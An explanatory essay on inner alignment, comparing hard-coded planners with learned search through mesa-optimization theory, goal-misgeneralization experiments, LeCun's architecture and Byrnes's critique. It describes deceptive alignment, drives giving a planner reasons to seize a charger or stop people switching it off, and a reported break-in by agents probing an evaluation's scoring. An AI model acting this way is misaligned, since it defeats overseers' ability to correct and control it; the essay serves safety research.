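# Hard-coded search and objectives versus learned optimization: which is safer for inner alignment?

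## What can be built in, and the 2019 argument for building in the search

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained AI system to pursue the goal that its training rewarded, rather than another goal that happened to earn the same rewards. The problem arises because developers do not write most of a modern AI system's behavior. They choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well. Nobody writes down the goal the network ends up with, if it has one.

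In an older way of building AI, the designers write a procedure that searches through possible plans and state the objective by which it ranks them, which leaves less to training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that building such a search procedure into a trained system might prevent some failures of inner alignment. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an architecture with planning built in. How much this helps depends on which parts the designers write and which they leave to training.

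### A maze robot and its parts

To plan its moves, a robot that has to find the door of a maze needs a *world model*, which predicts where each move will lead, and an *objective*, which scores the predicted outcomes. It also needs a *search*, which runs through sequences of moves and picks the one that scores best. The part that searches is the *planner*, and whatever scores the outcomes is the *evaluator*.

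A programmer can write all of this by hand. The world model is a floor plan, plus the rule that a step north moves the robot one square north unless a wall is in the way. The objective is a line of code that gives 1 point for standing at the door and 0 for anything else (a *hard-coded objective*). The search tries every one-step route, then every two-step route, and so on until one reaches the door (*hard-coded search*).

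Training can also supply any of these parts. The robot could learn its world model from a record of its past moves, and its objective from examples of situations with scores attached. A common example of such a *learned objective* is a reward model, which predicts the scores that people would give. Designers seldom set out to train search, however. They train a *policy*, a network that maps what the camera sees to a move, and this network may or may not try out routes internally and compare them. It could just as well solve mazes by a rule of thumb, such as keeping to the left-hand wall.

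A system can be partly hard-coded and partly learned. For instance, AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, combines a hand-written tree search with learned evaluations of the position.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to show how training can instill the wrong goal. Suppose a robot scores 1 for reaching a door, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. A robot that heads for doors and one that heads for red things will earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first will still find a door, while the second will competently navigate to the red objects.

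The paper's terms for this are now standard. The training algorithm is the *base optimizer*, and the score it uses to select a network is the *base objective*. If the trained network itself searches for good actions, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the goal it uses to evaluate those actions is its *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the base objective and what the designers want. The maze score is outer-aligned if the designers do want the robot to reach a door. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the goal the trained network pursues and the base objective. The red-seeker lacks it because its goal agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it *off-distribution*, in situations unlike those seen in training. The paper calls this *pseudo-alignment*. It is more worrying than a robot that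 merely gets lost among blue doors, because the red-seeker keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, a failure now known as *goal misgeneralization*.

### Why training might produce a search

The paper's main argument for why a network might learn to search, rather than rely on rules of thumb, is based on the base optimizer's limited "optimization power." Hubinger and colleagues measure this power in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The base optimizer can use its power during training to tune the network's responses, or it can use some of it to find a network that does its own optimizing later, case by case.

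Let the environment contain N different instances (N mazes, say), each of which calls for a completely different policy. Let P be the total power of the base optimizer, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and let x be the power that the trained network applies for itself whenever it meets an instance. Finding a network that can search that well costs the base optimizer f(x). What is left, P − f(x), goes into tuning, and the N instances have to share it. The network's own search is available in full every time. If training settles on whatever gives each instance the most power in total, the amount of learned search will be

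x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ],

where "argmax" means the x that makes the bracket largest, and f(x) may not exceed P.

The paper leaves f unspecified. If, for example, P = 1000 and f(x) = x², each further bit of search is harder to find than the last. Setting the derivative to zero then gives x* = N/2, until x* reaches about 31.6, where x² uses up the whole budget P.

| Instances (N) | Learned search (x*) | Power per instance | Power per instance with no learned search |
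|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 200 | 31.6 (the cap) | 31.6 | 5 |

With two mazes, memorizing both routes works almost as well as searching, since search adds a tenth of one percent. With 200 mazes, tuning alone would leave 5 bits for each maze, while a network that searches has more than six times as many. Diverse environments favor search in this sense. A network that searches can work out a new case on the spot, without needing the right response tuned in advance. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants get by on fairly simple responses that natural selection has tuned, while animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimizing themselves.

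The argument relies heavily on the assumption that f does not depend on N. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defends this on the grounds that search is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment, though it grants that the independence will not be complete. If the optimization power needed to find a good searcher instead rose in proportion to the number of instances, with f(x) = Nx², then x* would be one half for every N up to 4,000, and greater diversity would not favor search. The true relationship is presumably somewhere between these two cases, because useful search requires some knowledge of which options are worth trying and what will follow from them, and much of that knowledge is specific to a domain. The paper calls this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

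The 2019 paper also makes an argument from simplicity, which does not need many instances. Training tends to favor networks that admit a short description. For a single long maze, a list of every turn may take more space than a general method for finding paths, so a network under pressure to be simple could acquire the general method from only one maze. Neither argument shows that search does better in practice. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2021 attempt to map the disagreements in this area, lists as unsettled how much AlphaZero gains from its tree search compared with having a larger network.

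### Does built-in search displace learned search?

Hubinger and colleagues make two independent claims for hard-coding, in different parts of the paper. The first is that a network has less need to learn its own search if the designers supply a strong search procedure and the network only has to provide the objective.

The toy model, as it stands, does not support this claim. *Risks from Learned Optimization* does not apply the model to this case, but we can extend it by adding a fixed amount h of built-in search, so that the quantity to maximize becomes (P − f(x))/N + x + h. Since h is a constant, it raises the total but does not change x*. At N = 20, the network still acquires 10 bits of learned search, whether h is 0 or 1,000. This is because each additional bit of search adds the same value in this model, however many bits the system already has.

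The claim therefore holds only if search has diminishing returns. Suppose search is worth 10 ln(x + h), so that each extra bit adds less than the one before. At N = 20, the best x then satisfies x(x + h) = 100. With no built-in search, the best x is 10, as before. It falls to 5 when h is 15, to 2 when h is 48, and to 1 when h is 99. On these assumptions, built-in search does reduce learned search, but slowly and never quite to zero. The diminishing returns must also apply to search in particular. If they applied to the sum of tuning and search instead, built-in search would not change the best x.

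The condition is easy to accept for the maze robot. Once the planner has found the shortest route, further search doesn't help, so a network attached to the planner would not need its own path-finder. It is much less clear that an open-ended task, such as running a company, has a point where further search stops helping.

Adding x to h also assumes that one sort of search can stand in for the other, which Hubinger has since questioned. In 2021, on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP, Hubinger discussed MuZero, a game-playing program that runs a hand-written search over a learned world model with a learned objective. Hubinger said mesa-optimization might still arise inside one of the learned parts if the built-in search is not the sort the problem requires. The 2019 paper gives a reason to take this seriously, though in another context. Predicting people may involve reasoning about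 how they plan, and machinery that can reason about planning can probably also plan. If the maze contains a person the robot must avoid, a planner that searches over the robot's own steps does not forecast that person's route, so the world model may have to learn a search to do so. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* notes that a reader might hold the more hopeful view that hybrids of machine learning and hand-written symbolic methods are less prone to mesa-optimization than machine learning alone.

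### Does it give designers control of the objective?

The paper also argues that hard-coding the search gives designers access to the objective. They cannot set the mesa-objective of an ordinary trained policy, because the base optimizer selects networks by their outputs, and any internal goal that produces good outputs on the training data will pass. When the search is hard-coded, the objective is a separate component in a known place, and designers can write it or train it directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the base objective and joining it to a powerful built-in search. Training would then penalize a bad prediction even if it led to good behavior.

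An example from elsewhere in the paper shows how training the objective directly could help. In a training environment, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network whose objective is button presses and one whose objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so selection by behavior cannot distinguish them. But the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so a model trained to predict the reward moment by moment would get the timing wrong if it associated the reward with the press instead of the light. Training the objective directly therefore uses timing information in the training data that selection by behavior misses.

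The red doors are a harder case because the training data there contain no such evidence. A reward predictor that has learned "red" and one that has learned "door" make the same correct predictions in every training maze. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a learned model of the base objective "will still be underdetermined off-distribution", so the method does not by itself guarantee alignment. A strong planner may make matters worse, since it searches for whatever the predictor rates highest, including things rated highly by mistake. Pushing a proxy score up so far that the true score falls is called *overoptimization*.

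The designers could avoid this ambiguity by writing the objective themselves if the robot has a floor plan of the maze. If it sees only through a camera, the code that awards a point "at the door" needs some way to decide whether the image shows a door. If a trained classifier decides this, and every door in its training images was red, the same ambiguity returns, because the classifier may have learned to detect red things rather than doors.

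### Prevention or a change of name

When the paper's argument appeared as a series of online posts, one reader asked how hard-coding the search helps if the risk comes from a misaligned inner objective. A co-author replied that the argument at that point was only that hard-coding might prevent mesa-optimization, not that it would make the objective better aligned. Another participant thought the main benefit was control. With the search built in, a programmer can train the objective toward a chosen target or force it into a certain form, whereas in a large network with a learned search it is hard even to say which weights represent the objective. The same participant acknowledged that the objective might still be very wrong off-distribution.

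The authors also said in that discussion that systems with hard-coded search are not mesa-optimizers, though the paper is less strict and at one point refers to the "mesa-objective" of a system whose search is built in. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a 2020 post, Hubinger reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the wider question of whether a system's apparent goal still fits the base objective off-distribution. Under these definitions, a maze robot with a hand-written planner and a reward predictor that has learned "red" contains no mesa-optimizer, so it cannot have an inner alignment failure, but it still goes to the red objects. Hard-coding the search changes how the error is classified without removing it, which is a good reason to judge such designs by goal misgeneralization, a term that applies whether the search is learned or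 hand-written. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* would loosen the definitions, on the view that the most useful notion of a mesa-optimizer does not require explicit search, so even a network that has learned no search could still be one.

The absence of learned search could matter a great deal for one failure, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In this failure, a network with the wrong goal understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its goal. In a 2020 post, Hubinger counts this as an inner alignment problem on the assumption that deception requires mesa-optimization. If the assumption holds, learned parts that do no searching could not work out such a scheme by themselves. But the built-in planner could still arrive at the same plan if it had a wrong objective and a world model detailed enough to include the robot's own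 retraining.

How much this matters depends on how often networks learn to search. When Filan asked on AXRP how many trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger replied "I have no idea" and guessed that most systems of the time were not.

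## Game-playing networks: learned search and wrongly learned goals

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that built-in search might leave a network with less need to learn its own. Their example was Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure inside AlphaZero. Programs like AlphaZero make a good test case because researchers can switch off the search and look for signs of planning in the remaining network, and they have found some. Whether a network has learned the right goal is a separate question, studied mostly in simpler games.

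### How AlphaZero trains its network

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program built around one neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the network assigns each legal move a probability p and estimates the game's result as a number v, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The designers write the rest by hand, including the tree search and the rules of the game, which serve as the world model.

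To choose a move, the program simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step, it favors moves that it has seldom tried, moves with a high p, and moves that led to high values of v in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into its record of the moves that led there. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the program tries a move that only looks good less often once the simulations reach the opponent's best reply.

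The program plays games against itself using π, and the rules supply the final result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a. The first term pulls the value estimate toward the actual result, the second pulls the network's proposals toward the search's visit shares, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network guides the next searches, which in turn supply better targets. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine with a hand-crafted evaluator, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

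Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search runs 1,000 simulations, finds that the first move loses a knight two turns later, and ends with 100, 800 and 100 visits. The second term of the loss is then 1.24, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares. But the network has to produce its probabilities in a single pass, without running the search. To match such targets across many positions, it must detect that the knight will be lost, either by recognizing a pattern on the board or by working through the moves.

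The argument that built-in search displaces learned search therefore fits AlphaZero badly. It depends on the network being able to leave some of the work to the planner, but AlphaZero's loss scores the network's proposals before the planner has improved them. A stronger planner does not make up for a network that cannot look ahead, and it sets a target that reflects more lookahead. The pressure to learn search would presumably be weaker if training scored only the moves that the whole program finally played. Even under AlphaZero's loss, the network might meet the target by storing a very large number of patterns, so we would have to examine a trained network to find out whether it searches.

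### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an openly available chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal activations for each of the 64 squares. Even without search, its rating on the chess site Lichess exceeds 2600. Its developers trained it to reproduce the results of built-in tree searches by an earlier Leela model, so it did not learn from its own games. Jenner and colleagues consider this objective similar to AlphaZero's.

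Many chess positions require no calculation, so the researchers selected ones that probably do. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the about 22,500 that the main Leela network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second.

The main test was *activation patching*, which replaces a small part of the network's internal state and measures the effect on its output. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, such as one with an extra piece, for which the network rated the original best move lower. They copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the network was using the information stored there, its probability for the right move should fall. For the square where the third move lands, the fall at layer 10 averaged 1.88 in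 log odds, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle produced an average fall of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. They also trained a *probe*, a small model that reads the network's activations, to predict where the third move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained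 copy of the network. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the interventions are stronger evidence.

The study above followed only one line of play at a time, but a search has to compare options. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Corrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. But the head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and for some other patterns of moves no single head has much effect. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish true planning from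 sophisticated pattern matching.

Even where look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would choose at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They infer that a learned preference for safe play, sensible in most games, had overridden the calculation.

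The training target was not at fault, because the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles. The network's value estimate favored the position after the right move in 97% of cases. With enough search, the full engine finds the right move, presumably because the search follows the value estimates, which eventually outweigh the poor proposal. An advantage of built-in search is that it can correct a bad policy, but this relies on a sound evaluator.

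The Leela studies show that a built-in search does not stop a network from learning to look ahead. They do not show whether built-in search reduces learned look-ahead, because they include no comparison with a similar network trained without search results.

### Planning without a built-in search

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban without a built-in planner or a separate world model. Its recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself three times before each move. They cite earlier work in which agents of this type played Sokoban better than MuZero, which has a built-in search.

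The researchers first trained probes to predict, for every square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive passes through the network, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, sometimes several at once. In some levels the agent appeared to drop a blocked route and find a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which suggests the agent used the time to improve its plan.

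To test whether these plans affected behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, along with a pattern pointing toward the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested the interventions on 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those for patterns from random probes.

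| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence of search than the chess studies, since the researchers could watch a plan form and then change it. It supports the 2019 prediction that training can produce search even when the designers don't build it in. We can't tell from it how much difference a built-in planner would have made, because the Sokoban agent and Leela differ in game, architecture and training. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

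The experiment also does not reveal a separate goal inside the agent. In the successful interventions, the agent changed its route and still put every box on a target. The probes read where the agent and the boxes will go, but the results do not identify a component that scores those outcomes. Such a component may exist, but training could also have shaped the planning process so that it tends to produce winning moves, without storing a goal that researchers could locate or replace. The same applies to Leela's look-ahead. Chess and Sokoban are also poor places to look for a wrong goal, because winning means the same thing in every position. To find out what an agent has learned to pursue, researchers need situations in which the intended goal and a plausible substitute would lead the agent to act differently.

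### Wrong goals without evidence of search

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further.

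A maze experiment in the same paper resembles the red-door example in the previous section. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Pursuing either yellow objects or lines would have worked in training, and the agent usually chose by color.

The CoinRun agent has two learned parts, an *actor* (the policy) and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had therefore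 learned different substitutes for the coin.

This matters for hard-coded search because a planner would need something like the critic to evaluate states. If it searched for the states the critic rates highest, it would probably take the agent to the wall and stop there, wherever the coin was. Search could correct the policy's errors in Leela's failed puzzles because the value estimate was usually right. In CoinRun the critic was wrong as well as the actor, so search would only replace the actor's mistake with the critic's.

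None of this requires a mesa-optimizer, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate one. A rule such as "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" would account for the agent's behavior without any search. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise define the failure by behavior and note that it can occur without explicit search. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training it was often accompanied by a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the bot even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

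### Newer remedies and agents that plan

More recent work has tried changing the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average score with training for the lowest worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the policy's score. Suppose one CoinRun level in a thousand has its coin away from the wall. A policy that always runs to the end loses at most a tenth of a percent of its average reward, so training on the average may hardly correct it. However, its regret on that one level could be as large as possible, and training against the worst case would penalize it for that. The paper proves that a policy can come close to the best average score and still misgeneralize in this way, but that minimizing worst-case regret rules this out. In its grid-world experiments, standard training produced the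 failure, and existing regret-based methods resisted it better, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

The method needs training levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior. If every door in every maze the designers can generate is red, a robot that seeks red things has no more regret than one that seeks doors. An earlier proposal, *CoinRun* (2023), avoids this problem by letting the agent keep learning on the test levels without reward information. That requires access to the new situations before the agent's behavior in them matters.

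These remedies concern how training selects a policy, and in principle they could also apply to a learned evaluator. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent with a built-in planner scores its plans with a systematically biased learned reward model, a more accurate world model helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the evidence from the CoinRun critic.

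*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that generate possible targets and then plan toward them. It adds an estimator that judges whether the agent can reach a proposed target, so that the agent can reject impossible ones. Goal misgeneralization was not the work's original motivation, but it argues that the estimator reduces the problem by letting fewer bad targets through. This should help when the bad target does not exist or the agent cannot reach it. The estimator would not reject the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, because the agent can easily reach it.

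A direct test of hard-coding would be to give the CoinRun agent a hand-written planner and a learned reward predictor, train it on the original levels, and then move the coin. The timing of the reward distinguished the lamp from the button, but it would help the predictor little here, because the coin is against the wall and the agent reaches both at nearly the same moment. A few training levels with the coin elsewhere would probably help the predictor more, as they helped the policy.

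## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

In CoinRun, the learned critic was wrong about the goal. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and chairs the company AMI Labs, has proposed a design in which the learned critic only estimates a cost that the designers write and that training never changes. He set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and has since claimed that such systems would be safe by design.

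### One decision, step by step

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot tea to a table while a child plays on the floor. The *perception* module turns the camera image into a compact description of the room. A *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task, for example by making the table the goal. The *actor* proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the state of the room after each one, and a *cost* module scores the predictions. The actor adjusts the movements to lower the cost and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The robot then starts to move, takes a new image and plans again.

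In the 2022 paper, the cost has two parts. The *intrinsic cost*, which the designers hard-wire, is a single number for how bad a state is. LeCun compares it to discomfort, and it might rise with extreme heat, a strong force on a joint or a low battery. The *critic* is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) also described a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and fixed *guardrail* objectives, which penalize unsafe states at every step of the plan.

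Combining the two descriptions, the planner looks for the actions that minimize

T(s_H) + G(s_1) + … + G(s_H) + V(s_H),

where s_1 to s_H are the predicted states, T is the distance from the goal at the end, G is the fixed cost of a state, and V is the critic's estimate of the fixed cost still to come. With some invented numbers, the robot's options might look like this:

| Plan | Task | Fixed cost | Critic | Total |
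|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, close to the child | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Around the sofa | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The critic adds 2 to the longer route because it will leave the battery low. The robot goes around the sofa.

The designers write the search and the fixed cost, while training supplies perception, the world model and the critic. The search can be any of several standard methods, including the tree search used in AlphaZero. The 2022 paper leaves open how to train the configurator.

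The fixed cost protects the child only if the learned parts are right. If the world model wrongly predicts that the child will move away, the direct route has a fixed cost of 0 and the robot takes it. The guardrail is intact and scores the prediction correctly, but the prediction is false. The designers also have to get the weights right. If passing close to the child cost 1 instead of 8, the robot would take the direct route even with a perfect prediction.

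### The claim of safety by design

LeCun wants AI systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training, which developers use, for example, to make a language model refuse harmful requests. In his Harvard lecture, LeCun argued that language models cannot be made reliable without a major redesign, because they produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500.

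This formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot repair earlier ones. A model that checks and revises its work violates the second assumption. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, Jo (2026) reports that LeCun acknowledges AI can now prove mathematical theorems, which would be very unlikely if errors built up as the formula predicts.

LeCun has a better argument, which does not rely on the formula. At a panel in Seoul in October 2026, as Nam reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he argued that a system must "predict the consequences of its own actions" for anyone to be sure it will act safely. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report of the same event, he said that a goal-driven system could check safety constraints before acting. He acknowledged that this is not simple,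 but thinks engineering can solve it.

LeCun also sees recent security incidents as engineering failures. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. LeCun said that the agents did what people had asked and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in, but that is little evidence of whether a planner with guardrails would be safe.

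Developers can also add search to a language model by having it generate many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best, as LeCun and Manyika discuss in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). The distinctive part of LeCun's design is its fixed cost function, so the case for its safety depends on what the designers put in that function.

### Byrnes's critique of the fixed cost

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objects that LeCun does not specify the intrinsic cost. The 2022 paper suggests ingredients such as pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company, but gives no code for them and no detailed argument that a system with these drives would be controllable or kind.

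Byrnes argues that some of the drives would work against human control. If the objective penalizes a low battery and people might refuse to recharge the robot, the planner has a reason to secure a charger it can use without permission. Curiosity creates a similar incentive if people might not give the robot enough new things to explore. The designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks a capable system may need curiosity to learn. Useful goals raise the same problem, since a system with the goal of designing a better solar cell cannot do so after someone switches it off. The tea robot is unlikely to reason this way if it plans only a few seconds of movement, but the argument is about much more capable planners, which LeCun also hopes to build.

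The drives that are supposed to make the system kind are even harder to write. Code can read a battery level, but nobody knows how to write a rule that recognizes joy in a nearby person. Byrnes guesses that LeCun might intend for people to watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby person is happy or in pain. The designers would then train a model to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and place it inside the intrinsic cost. Freezing stops later training from changing the model, but the objective is still learned, and Hubinger and colleagues conceded that learned objectives are underdetermined outside the training distribution.

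Two learned parts, the frozen score and the critic, would then have to cope with unfamiliar situations. A robot that kept people in bed on a morphine drip might get the highest scores for company, joy and praise. The critic has to estimate how much intrinsic cost an unfamiliar plan will bring. Byrnes associates errors in the score with outer alignment and errors in the critic with inner alignment. This use of "inner alignment" is broader than Hubinger's, because the critic can be wrong without having learned to search.

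The built-in search makes both problems worse, because it would tend to find plans that these two parts overrate. Byrnes imagines a system that gives high scores to films of happy people and starts editing its own. It finds that certain odd textures score higher than any real scene, and then has a reason to stop people from turning the film off. A penalty on unfamiliar plans might prevent this, but Byrnes expects the obvious versions would also stop the system from learning and inventing things.

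Byrnes does think the architecture gives developers more ways to intervene, because they know which part is the world model and which is the critic, even if they cannot interpret the numbers inside. He also thinks that a world model in a system of this general kind is unlikely to develop a planner with its own goals, and that developers could guard against it. This supports part of the 2019 case for hard-coding. A commenter replied that the labels could be misleading, because the actor and the critic would probably both learn some planning. The look-ahead in Leela and the planning in the Sokoban agent make that plausible.

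### Replies to the critique

In his Harvard lecture, given after Byrnes's critique, LeCun defined the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" but still did not explain how to write them.

Another commenter defended the design by arguing that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal description of a scene rather than the raw camera image, so a trick with textures might not work. Byrnes accepts that this could make the frozen score more reliable. But people would then have to label internal states that they cannot easily interpret. The world model's descriptions may also change as it learns, while the score stays the same.

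LeCun wrote a vision paper that only sketches the other parts of the system too, which could also excuse the lack of detail about the cost module. But Byrnes considers that module a special case. He compares the paper to a plan to engineer a new intelligent species and work out later whether it will care about people. If researchers solved everything else first, they could know how to build a capable system before they knew how to make it kind.

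Most people have drives toward kindness as well as selfish ones, which is some evidence that a solution exists. Byrnes finds this a decent argument and guesses that the brain's version of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. However, nobody knows what those lines are, and they might produce kindness only in a creature with a human body and upbringing.

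LeCun and Byrnes therefore disagree more about when to solve the problem than about whether it can be solved. LeCun treats safety constraints as part of the engineering still to be done. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop other work on the architecture until they know what to put in the cost function. The case for waiting is stronger if search tends to exploit errors in the learned parts, and researchers have begun to measure this in small planners.

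### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether planners find better plans when they search for longer. As in LeCun's design, these planners use a fixed search procedure and a world model that makes predictions in a learned representation. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a position shown in a goal image. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It then samples 300 more that resemble those 30, and does this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

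The predicted cost kept falling, but the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the researchers extended the search to 60. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in the standard search, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44% did.

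Much of the Wall result comes from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The world model learned both rates and underestimated by half how much an action would change the agent's position. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the planner succeeded on 82% of problems and lost only 5% of those it had solved.

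The mistake is still informative, because the model's error on held-out data had looked normal. It also doesn't explain the losses on the other tasks. With the same search method, the planner lost 16% of the problems it had solved in a task that involved moving a cube with a robot arm, and 47% in another arm-control task. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

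LeCun's guardrails would have to detect bad plans from predictions like these. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance, and that several tests for unfamiliar predictions did little better. For all but one of the failed plans, the world model predicted a final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. A guardrail that examined only the predicted states would presumably approve a harmful plan if the model predicted a harmless result.

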